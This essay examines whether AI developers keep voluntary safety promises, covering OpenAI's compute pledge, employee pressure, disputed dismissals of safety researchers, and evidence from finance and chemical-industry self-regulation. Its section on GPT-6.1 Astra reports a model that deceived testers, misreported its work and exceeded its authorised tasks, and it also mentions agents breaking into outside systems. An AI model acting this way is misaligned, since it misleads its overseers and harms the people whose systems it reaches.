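The figure could mean a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four, which comes to 5% a year. On either reading, the team's share of OpenAI's total capacity would shrink as the company bought more chips.

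Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had fallen behind "shiny products" (reported in the Egyptian newspaper Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*). About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20% (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024).

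OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work through its wider research. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. John Schulman, a co-founder whom OpenAI had put in charge of its safety work after dissolving the team, gave a more favourable account of its leaders when he left for Anthropic that August. He said he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it, according to *OpenAI продовжує трясти* by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal.

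The simplest explanation is that OpenAI broke its promise because its products needed the chips. ChatGPT was growing quickly, and chips used for long-term research could not serve customers. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power later in the promise's four-year term, since research teams often need time before they can use a large allocation well. The reported refusals make this less likely, because a team that keeps asking for chips presumably has a use for them. Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. On balance, the evidence suggests that OpenAI broke its promise, though the company would have to publish its allocations to settle the matter.

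The team may have received more chips than it would have without the pledge, even though OpenAI broke it. The announcement also helped OpenAI recruit, because researchers could expect to have the means to do serious work. OpenAI received that benefit in July 2023 and had set no date for checking the allocation.

Two named people were responsible for the promise, but they did not control the budget. No product launch depended on the team getting its chips, and OpenAI did not publish how many the team had received. When the two left, nobody outside the company could see who, if anyone, had taken over responsibility for the promise.

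### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also less inclined to stop before a task was complete, an advantage OpenAI gave up by withholding it (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within permitted limits.

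OpenAI tested a model, disliked the results and gave up a planned launch, which is the sort of decision that safety commitments should produce. It is less clear whether any particular promise led to it. In the remarks that Ray and Rai quote, Jain said that the model did not meet OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment, but did not mention a threshold in OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI might have applied the same bar if it had never published anything.

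OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product for customers, so a company with no safety policy might have held it back too. A fault that harmed outsiders but didn't trouble customers would have been a harder test of OpenAI's motives.

OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The public mood was also against a risky launch. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and the company had just paused some training after another incident. Its developer conference and the signing of the White House Accord both fell on the day after the announcement. Being seen to show restraint helped OpenAI more that week than it would have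 in a quieter one.

All of these explanations may be partly true. A release bar can have its own effect even when customers and journalists want the same outcome, because it gives the safety team a reason to run the tests and bring the results to whoever decides. Outsiders would learn more from knowing who made the decision and what OpenAI had written beforehand about how much deception would stop a launch.

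OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted in November some of what it had rejected in September. An outsider would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same test to tell which.

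### Employees as an audience

Employees can check whether their company is keeping a promise while there is still time to change course, because they see test results and hear about launches before outsiders do. They can also put pressure on the people who decide, since a manager whose best researchers resign has fewer people to do the work. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that their staff will come to see them as the villains and that recruiting will become harder.

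The exit papers that embarrassed Altman are a clear example of success. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their freedom to criticise the company and the shares they had already earned. At least one former employee had refused to sign, saying this meant giving up shares worth several times the family's other wealth. Al-Wafd reports that within days OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the terms or cancel anyone's shares. Altman said he had not known about the clause. The cause is easier to identify here than in the three cases above, because OpenAI kept the clause until the report appeared and removed it immediately afterwards. Removing it also required little sacrifice, at least compared with delaying a model.

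Staff who asked for more expensive changes had to wait longer. Five people told The Indian Express that OpenAI employees had been warning its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The large transfer of engineers did not happen until August 2026.

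Open letters let employees act together, which makes it harder for a company to single anyone out. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower AI development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Of the signers, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that spread widely. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research.

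That sequence suggests that staff influenced what their leaders said, but it does not show that they were the main influence. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many other people, and KSL reported that some critics thought the two chief executives were courting investors before their companies' stock-market listings. Coxon himself was reacting partly to an outside investigation of the attack, which he described in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* as a moment of shock.

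Employees who resign also lose their influence inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then loses its most effective critics. A safety researcher who resigns can speak more freely, but can no longer see the test results or argue in the meeting where colleagues decide whether to launch.

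### Reporting channels and the dismissals of October 2026

An internal reporting channel should let staff object without resigning. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for an end to retaliation against people who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

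Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to run an anonymous channel where employees who work on catastrophic risk can report concerns. The company must update the person who reported a concern every month on what it has done, and must share reports with its directors every quarter. These rules help concerns reach the top of the company, but the directors can still decide to do nothing.

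A channel also does little good if people are afraid to use it, and that fear became a public issue in October 2026. Two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord, it dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies not to build models whose written reasoning people can no longer follow. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

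OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

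According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the employees it dismissed of leaking secret details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its investigators examined their phones and found that some of the employees had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

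The three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Korbak says that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, which was his job, and gave this reason only verbally. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. Nearly a year earlier, she had asked the company to remove her access. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said that it had no problem with the access itself.

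Outsiders cannot resolve this dispute on the public evidence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so nobody can check what its investigation found. The three say they never received a written account of what they had supposedly mishandled, so they cannot answer the accusation in detail. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because it has promised to protect its models from theft and could not do so if employees decided for themselves which designs to share.

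The dismissals may discourage other employees from raising safety concerns, whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise them or to talk to outside organisations. He is a party to the dispute, but staff could be afraid even if OpenAI did not retaliate against anyone, because they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations.

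Anthropic has set such a boundary in its arrangement with METR, telling employees that they should share information with METR's staff, except for certain categories such as the designs of its models. OpenAI's November agreements leave the company more control over what its employees can pass on. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, may not publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to thezvi. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, Head Topics reported. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee cannot use this route to report a problem without the company knowing.

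## What breaking a promise costs a company

Employees can penalize a company for breaking a promise, for example by resigning. Customers, investors and governments can also penalize it, but only if they learn of the breach and care enough to act.

### A simple model of the decision

The earlier comparison of expected loss with gain becomes more useful if it counts costs inside the company separately. A company that cares only about cost will keep a promise when

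*p* × *L* + *S* ≥ *G*

Here *p* is the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and *L* is the loss they then impose. *S* is the harm inside the company, such as resignations and harder recruiting, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose a company could release a model two months early by skipping a promised round of tests. In this invented example, the early release is worth $2 billion, and outsiders have a 60% chance of noticing the broken promise. If they notice, the company loses $1.5 billion, so the expected loss from outside is 0.6 × $1.5 billion, or $0.9 billion. The company will therefore keep its promise only if breaking it would also cost at least $1.1 billion internally.

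| Change to the example | *p* × *L* | *S* needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| An inspector raises *p* to 0.9 | $1.35 billion | $0.65 billion |
| Angrier customers double *L* to $3 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| A rival gets close and *G* rises to $3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Everyone notices but few care (*p* = 1, *L* = $0.1 billion) | $0.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

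The last row shows why more transparency may not be enough. Better monitoring raises *p*, but if *L* is small, the company still faces almost no expected cost from outside. In the row above, each extra dollar of gain requires another dollar of expected cost to offset it.

This inequality predicts whether the company keeps its promise, but not whether the promise changed anything. Outsiders may be angry about a skipped test even if the company never promised to run it. Suppose they would impose a loss of $1.2 billion without a promise and $1.5 billion with one. Promising then adds only $0.3 billion to *L*, or $0.18 billion after multiplying by the 60% chance of detection. The promise changes the company's decision only if that addition is enough to make it run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

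The model also leaves out sincere motives. Executives who believe that a test could prevent a disaster may run it even if nobody would find out they had skipped it. Counting their conscience as part of *S* would make the model fit any kept promise, since one could always assume a large enough conscience, and it would no longer predict anything. The model assumes that executives know *p* and *L*, but in practice they guess, and people in a hurry may guess low. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker.

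### How researchers separate reputation from fines

Researchers can't observe *L* directly, but they can estimate it for publicly traded companies from share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. If news of misconduct makes investors expect customers to leave or lenders to charge more, the share price can fall immediately, before any lost sales appear in the accounts.

An event study measures that fall. Researchers use how a company's shares normally move with the market to estimate what their return would have been without the news. They subtract this estimate from the actual return to get the abnormal return. For example, if a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 1% on the day a regulator announces a fine, the share should have risen 1.2%. If it falls 1.8% instead, the abnormal return is −3%.

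Part of that 3% is the fine and any compensation the company has to pay. Shareholders would lose that money even if nobody thought worse of the company, so researchers subtract it. If these payments come to 0.5% of the company's value, the remaining 2.5% is the estimated reputational loss.

The method needs news that surprises investors, legal costs they can see, and no other big news about the company at the same time. American cases often don't meet these conditions, because news of the investigation, the penalty and later private lawsuits can come out over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used British cases, which meet them better. During the period they studied, British financial regulators generally announced a case only after they had finished it, and the announcement stated the fine and usually the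 compensation. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare.

Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases from January 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation amount was unclear, or a change of ownership or other news could have confused the result. In the remaining 40, shares fell by an average of 1.68%, relative to their normal pattern, between the day before the announcement and the day after. Fines accounted for 0.15 percentage points and compensation for 0.12, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together.

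### Who the misconduct harms

The average covers two kinds of case with very different results. In 26 cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage products or giving shareholders important news late. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, people who do not trade with the company, for instance when banks broke the rules against money laundering.

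| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Estimated reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%, which may be chance) |

For a company worth £10 billion, the averages in the middle column equal £31 million in fines and compensation and another £231 million in reputational losses. The companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, but their share prices did not measurably fall.

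Armour and colleagues attribute the difference to what the victims can do next. A customer who has bought a bad product can go elsewhere or demand better terms, and other customers who hear about it can do the same. Someone harmed by a money launderer was probably never a customer of the launderer's bank, so they have no business to withdraw. The bank's customers have lost nothing, so they have little reason to leave.

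Armour and colleagues also considered whether share prices fell because of lost profits instead, since a company that has to stop a lucrative practice will earn less. But among the cases that harmed customers or investors, shares did not fall further when the misconduct had clearly been profitable. The sample is small, though, with only 14 third-party cases, so the average fall in those cases could still have been 1%. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put back most of the cases they had dropped, although the falls were smaller and less certain.

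The evidence on environmental violations is similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that violators' shares lost value, but only by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Where the size of the penalty was known, shares fell more when fines and damages were larger. The kind of harm made no clear difference.

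Reputation could still have played a small part. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss looked like lost reputation, but this could have been chance. The data also came from a single newspaper and ended in 2000, before social media and before many investors cared about companies' environmental records. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent cases and found smaller falls in share prices and still no clear reputational loss.

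Deceiving investors costs a company much more. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts. They estimated that lost reputation accounted for two thirds of the resulting loss in value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The estimate of lost reputation excludes the fall in value caused by investors learning the company's true finances.

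All of these companies had broken a law or a regulator's rule, or been accused of it. When a company breaks a voluntary promise, there is usually no regulator to announce it. If the company denies the breach or says that critics have misread the promise, customers and investors have to judge for themselves, and many won't bother.

### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Emissions targets are closer to the promises AI companies make. They are public, mostly voluntary, and often more precise than a safety commitment, since they include a number and a year. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, examined what happened to targets that ended in 2020.

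The news site CarbonCopy reported that, of 1,041 companies, 9% missed their climate targets and another 31% stopped mentioning theirs. Finland's national airline, Finnair, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

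The companies that missed their targets suffered little for it. Researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They also found no significant increase in critical press coverage, drop in environmental ratings or change in shareholder proposals. Journalists were more likely to report a result that the company had disclosed than to establish it independently, so a company that kept quiet about a failure had a good chance of avoiding coverage.

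In the model's terms, *p* was low, and *L* seems to have been low even for companies that could be shown to have missed their targets. Two other explanations are possible, but neither accounts well for the lack of coverage of targets that vanished or for the unchanged environmental ratings. Investors may have worked out years earlier that a company would miss its target, and its share price may already have adjusted. The deadline also fell in the first year of the pandemic, when investors and journalists had more urgent things to follow.

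Investors may also not want companies to keep such promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, found that share prices tended to fall when companies announced emissions targets, and fell further when the targets looked more credible. The companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently recognised the serious promises and expected them to cost money. If so, shareholders may be relieved to hear that a company has quietly dropped its target.

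Some of those companies followed through anyway. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is partly because executive pay is tied to environmental goals, so executives can lose pay for missing a target even if shareholders don't mind. In the model, this incentive belongs in *S* because it doesn't depend on an outside reaction.

### What the audiences for AI promises see and want

The table sets out what each group outside an AI company can see of its conduct and what it mostly wants.

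| Audience | What they can see | What they mostly want |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Faults in the product, outages, leaks of their own data | A reliable model, confidentiality and a good price |
| Investors | Accounts, growth, filings and press reports | High returns and no expensive surprises |
| Governments | Published reports, and whatever they can demand or test | Public safety, economic growth and an advantage over other countries |
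| Press | Published documents and what insiders tell reporters | A story that readers care about and reporters can support |
| Rivals | New products, published policies and what recruits tell them | Customers, skilled staff and no costs that competitors avoid |

Customers respond quickly when a fault embarrasses them. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures by chatbots and similar systems, found that damage to reputation was the main harm to the organisations using the systems in almost 90% of incidents. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the organisation often took the system offline, as the parcel company DPD did with its chatbot. However, failures usually get into such a collection because someone publicised them, so damage to reputation was likely to dominate. The incidents were also faults that customers could see for themselves, unlike a skipped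 safety test.

Customers sometimes gain from a broken promise. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT the chips it had promised to its Superalignment team, any effect customers noticed might have been a faster product.

Investors can react within hours to a visible mistake by an AI system. *RealHarm* says that a factual error in a promotional video for the chatbot Bard contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The case shows that one such mistake can cost a company a lot of money, but it is poor evidence about broken promises. Alphabet had not broken a safety commitment, and investors were probably asking whether Google could compete in AI. The $100 billion is also not an estimate of lost reputation in the sense used by event studies, which would first remove the movement of the wider market.

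Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, so their filings give some idea of which AI harms they expect investors to care about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with a database of AI incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after, half involved a type of risk that the company had warned of neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

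Coverage varied widely by type of risk. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of incidents where a system had failed or come under attack, but in only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as by damaging the supply of news or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm Alphabet had warned of in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a kind of harm Alphabet had not warned of in its filings.

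These figures describe what companies disclose, and a company can leave out a risk that would cost it money. The results also depend on how finely one divides the types of risk. But even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any kind of AI harm as a match, companies had given no warning in about a quarter of the incidents.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market? (2026)* tests whether investors across the market demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. It predicts that they are less likely to do so when the news is about AI systems failing or proving unsafe, because many such failures still affect only particular systems and their users. Even if investors don't demand a higher return for this risk, a failure could still be very expensive for the company responsible.

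**Governments** can penalize a company most heavily, because they can pass laws as well as withdraw their business. But a government that hopes to lead the world in AI may hesitate to punish its most successful developer. After OpenAI's security incidents in the summer of 2026, the White House reached a voluntary agreement with developers, while California already had a law on safety frameworks.

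**The press** can produce quick results when the problem is easy to fix, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. But *Fortune* reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team hadn't received its promised computing power only after OpenAI had dissolved the team. Reporters on AI have more worried employees willing to talk to them than reporters on emissions targets do. When companies try harder to stop leaks, *p*, the chance that a broken promise is exposed, falls.

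Rivals know the technology well enough to spot a breach that others would miss, and they could use the breach to win customers or recruit unhappy staff. But a company that accuses a competitor of skipping safety precautions invites scrutiny of its own record. A rival may find it easier to skip the same precautions, and some safety policies explicitly allow for this. In that case, the first company's breach reduces what its rivals lose by doing the same.

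### Why catastrophic risk falls mostly on third parties

If a developer skips a promised test and releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be neither customers nor shareholders of the company. Evidence from banks and polluters suggests that harming such people costs a company little beyond what the law makes it pay.

An epidemic would threaten customers and investors along with everyone else, but they would not protect themselves by leaving the developer that put them at risk. A bank worried about leaked data can move that data to another supplier and be safer the same day. If it cancels its contract over fears of biological weapons, the model remains available to everyone else and the bank's staff are in almost as much danger as before. The bank bears the full cost of switching but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Allmendinger and colleagues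 similarly argue that harms to society fall on everyone and therefore give no single victim a way to hold the company to account.

A broken safety promise usually doesn't lead to a disaster. If a skipped test would have found a serious danger once in a hundred releases, then 99 times out of a hundred nothing happens and the company looks as though it was right to save the time. An audience that reacts only to harm will therefore let nearly all breaches pass. To deter them, it would have to punish companies for taking the risk, which rarely happens, as the example of companies that missed their emissions targets shows.

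When harm does occur, it may be far larger than anything the company can lose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that causes $5 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so even if the company's value falls to zero, they bear a tenth of the harm. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore take more risk than the public would accept.

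In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues concluded from their British results that regulators should set much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market penalizes such harm so little.

Some safety promises serve a company's customers or shareholders as well as the public. Stolen model weights could help a terrorist, but they are also a very valuable asset, so shareholders have their own reason to want them protected. A model that lies about its work is a long-term danger, but it is also a nuisance to paying customers today. Reputation should do most to make companies keep promises like these, and least for promises about rare catastrophes or about models that a company uses only internally.

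### The case that AI companies have more to lose

Even if all of this evidence is right, breaking a promise might still seriously harm an AI developer. Banks and manufacturers sell things that people have understood for a long time. A hospital or law firm that uses an AI model sends confidential material to a system it cannot inspect, and may build its own services on that system for years. The customer has to rely on what the developer says about how the model behaves and who can see the data. If the developer has misled the public about safety testing, the customer might reasonably doubt its other claims.

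Governments have even more reason to care whether a developer keeps its promises, since they may want to use its models for sensitive work. They also regulate developers, so a company that embarrasses officials and loses their trust could lose a contract and face a stricter law.

The sums are also large. A 2.31% loss, the British average for harm to customers or investors, would cost a developer worth $1 trillion about $23 billion. Replacing the $1.5 billion in the earlier example with this figure gives an expected loss of nearly $14 billion against a gain of $2 billion, so the company keeps its promise even if the breach costs nothing internally.

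That figure is hard to apply to AI companies because larger companies in the British sample tended to lose a smaller share of their value, and a typical safety breach looks more like the cases in which the loss was zero. The bigger disagreement is over whether a company's dishonesty towards the public makes customers worry about how it will treat them. Customers of the banks that broke money-laundering rules did not seem to worry. But those banks had a regulator watching over their customers' interests, and failing to carry out checks is not the same as breaking a public promise. Customers of an AI company have less information to judge it by, so they may learn more from a broken promise.

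The argument is most convincing for a developer that wins customers partly by presenting itself as more careful than its competitors. Its safety promises are part of what it sells, so breaking them misleads customers who chose it for that reason. As OpenAI and Anthropic move to the stock market, investors could be misled too. If investors thought safety mattered to the company's value, a false statement about safety in shareholder documents could become a case of deceiving investors, the kind of misconduct that Karpoff, Lee and Martin found so expensive.

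No published study appears to have measured how much an AI developer's reputation suffers when it breaks a safety promise. The closest research, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, but an incident can happen without the company breaking a promise.

It would be hard to measure how breaking a safety commitment affects a company's share price. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they made their early commitments. Google and Microsoft did, but they earn money from so many other products that the effect of a modest loss of trust in their AI safety work could be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Breaches also tend to emerge slowly and be disputed, so there is no single day on which investors learn the facts. The Accord's deadline for hiring an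 auditor is more suitable than most commitments for this kind of measurement, because a listed company that misses it will do so on a known date and will find it hard to deny.

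## What pledges and disclosure have done in other industries

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them have signed the same pledges, so researchers have few non-signatories to compare them with. The United States has thousands of chemical plants, mines and factories, and government agencies have kept records on them for decades. Some owners joined a voluntary programme or had to publicise their safety records, while owners of similar sites did neither. Researchers can use the second group to estimate what the first would have done anyway.

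### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose some factories join a safety programme and others don't, and researchers count injuries per 1,000 workers in the year before the programme and a year after it starts. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Non-members | 10 | 6 | −4 |

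If dangerous factories were more likely to join the programme and injuries were falling everywhere, two simple comparisons would mislead. Comparing member factories with others in the later year, when members had 14 injuries and the others had 6, would make the programme seem to increase danger. Looking only at the fall of 6 injuries among members would give the programme too much credit, because injuries were also falling elsewhere.

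Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-members' change from the members' change: −6 − (−4) = −2. This treats the non-members' fall of 4 as the fall the members would have had anyway, perhaps because of better machinery or stricter laws. The programme may explain the members' remaining fall of 2.

This calculation removes the effect of the members' higher starting point, but it doesn't correct for every kind of selection. If some owners joined because they had just ordered safer machinery, injuries at their factories would have fallen faster than elsewhere anyway, and the method would credit the programme with the machinery's effect. Researchers have to assume that injuries would have changed in the same way in both groups without the programme, an assumption called parallel trends. They can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier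 years.

The comparison also depends on whether the change is measured as a number of injuries or as a percentage. In the example, injuries fell by 30% among members and 40% among non-members, so members improved less in percentage terms. When two groups start with very different injury levels, a researcher has to decide whether the same outside forces would have reduced injuries in each group by the same number or the same percentage.

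### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

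The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for how much pollution a company had to cut. A member could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as persuasion without enforcement. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any.

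King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which larger industrial sites report how much of each listed chemical they release each year. Their data covered 3,606 sites owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases by toxicity and compared each site's total with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

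The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more for their size and line of business. Heavy polluters had more to gain from membership, which offered advice on cutting pollution and some protection from critics.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked only at how each company changed as it joined or left, the difference was still negative but could have been due to chance. They also compared the years before and after 1990, and found that non-members' yearly emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member that looked only at its own record could easily have believed that Responsible Care was working.

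King and Lenox mention that the programme may have mainly influenced companies that had not joined, because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to them. Comparing members with non-members would then understate its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) raised further doubts about the earlier results in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. Few companies joined or left during the period, so those that did provided little evidence. King and Lenox had also relied on reports of how each site's output changed from year to year. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that these reports were unreliable because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter the change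 as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They handled selection with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose a company faces strict local rules at its plant in New Jersey. It has to clean up there anyway, so joining costs it less, and because companies join as a whole, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too. The New Jersey rules don't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plants of such companies become cleaner than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason.

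Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method fails if companies carry what they learn from one plant to another, because the rules in New Jersey would then affect Louisiana. The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which used a somewhat different sample, found increases of 7–9% in some analyses and no clear change in others. Neither the draft nor the later version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

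A pledge could increase pollution by relieving the pressure on those who sign it. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because a company accused of harming its neighbours can point to the codes as evidence that it takes care. With that protection, the company may put less effort into controlling pollution, and the public can't easily tell it apart from members that take the codes seriously.

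The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar methods on 2,963 plants and found an improvement among members. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Managers may therefore need less enforcement to follow a code that helps them prevent accidents.

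The industry later tightened the rules. By 2002 it was responding to criticism of the programme by citing a new management system and a security code with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Since 2005 all members have needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of the programme. The poor results on pollution therefore apply to Responsible Care during the period when members graded themselves.

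### A numerical target: the 33/50 programme

Responsible Care had no numerical target, but a separate programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and the country met the 50% target a year early.

That success is weak evidence that the pledge worked. The EPA measured progress towards the target from 1988, three years before it launched the programme, so it counted cuts that companies had made before they were asked to join. It also counted cuts by companies that never joined.

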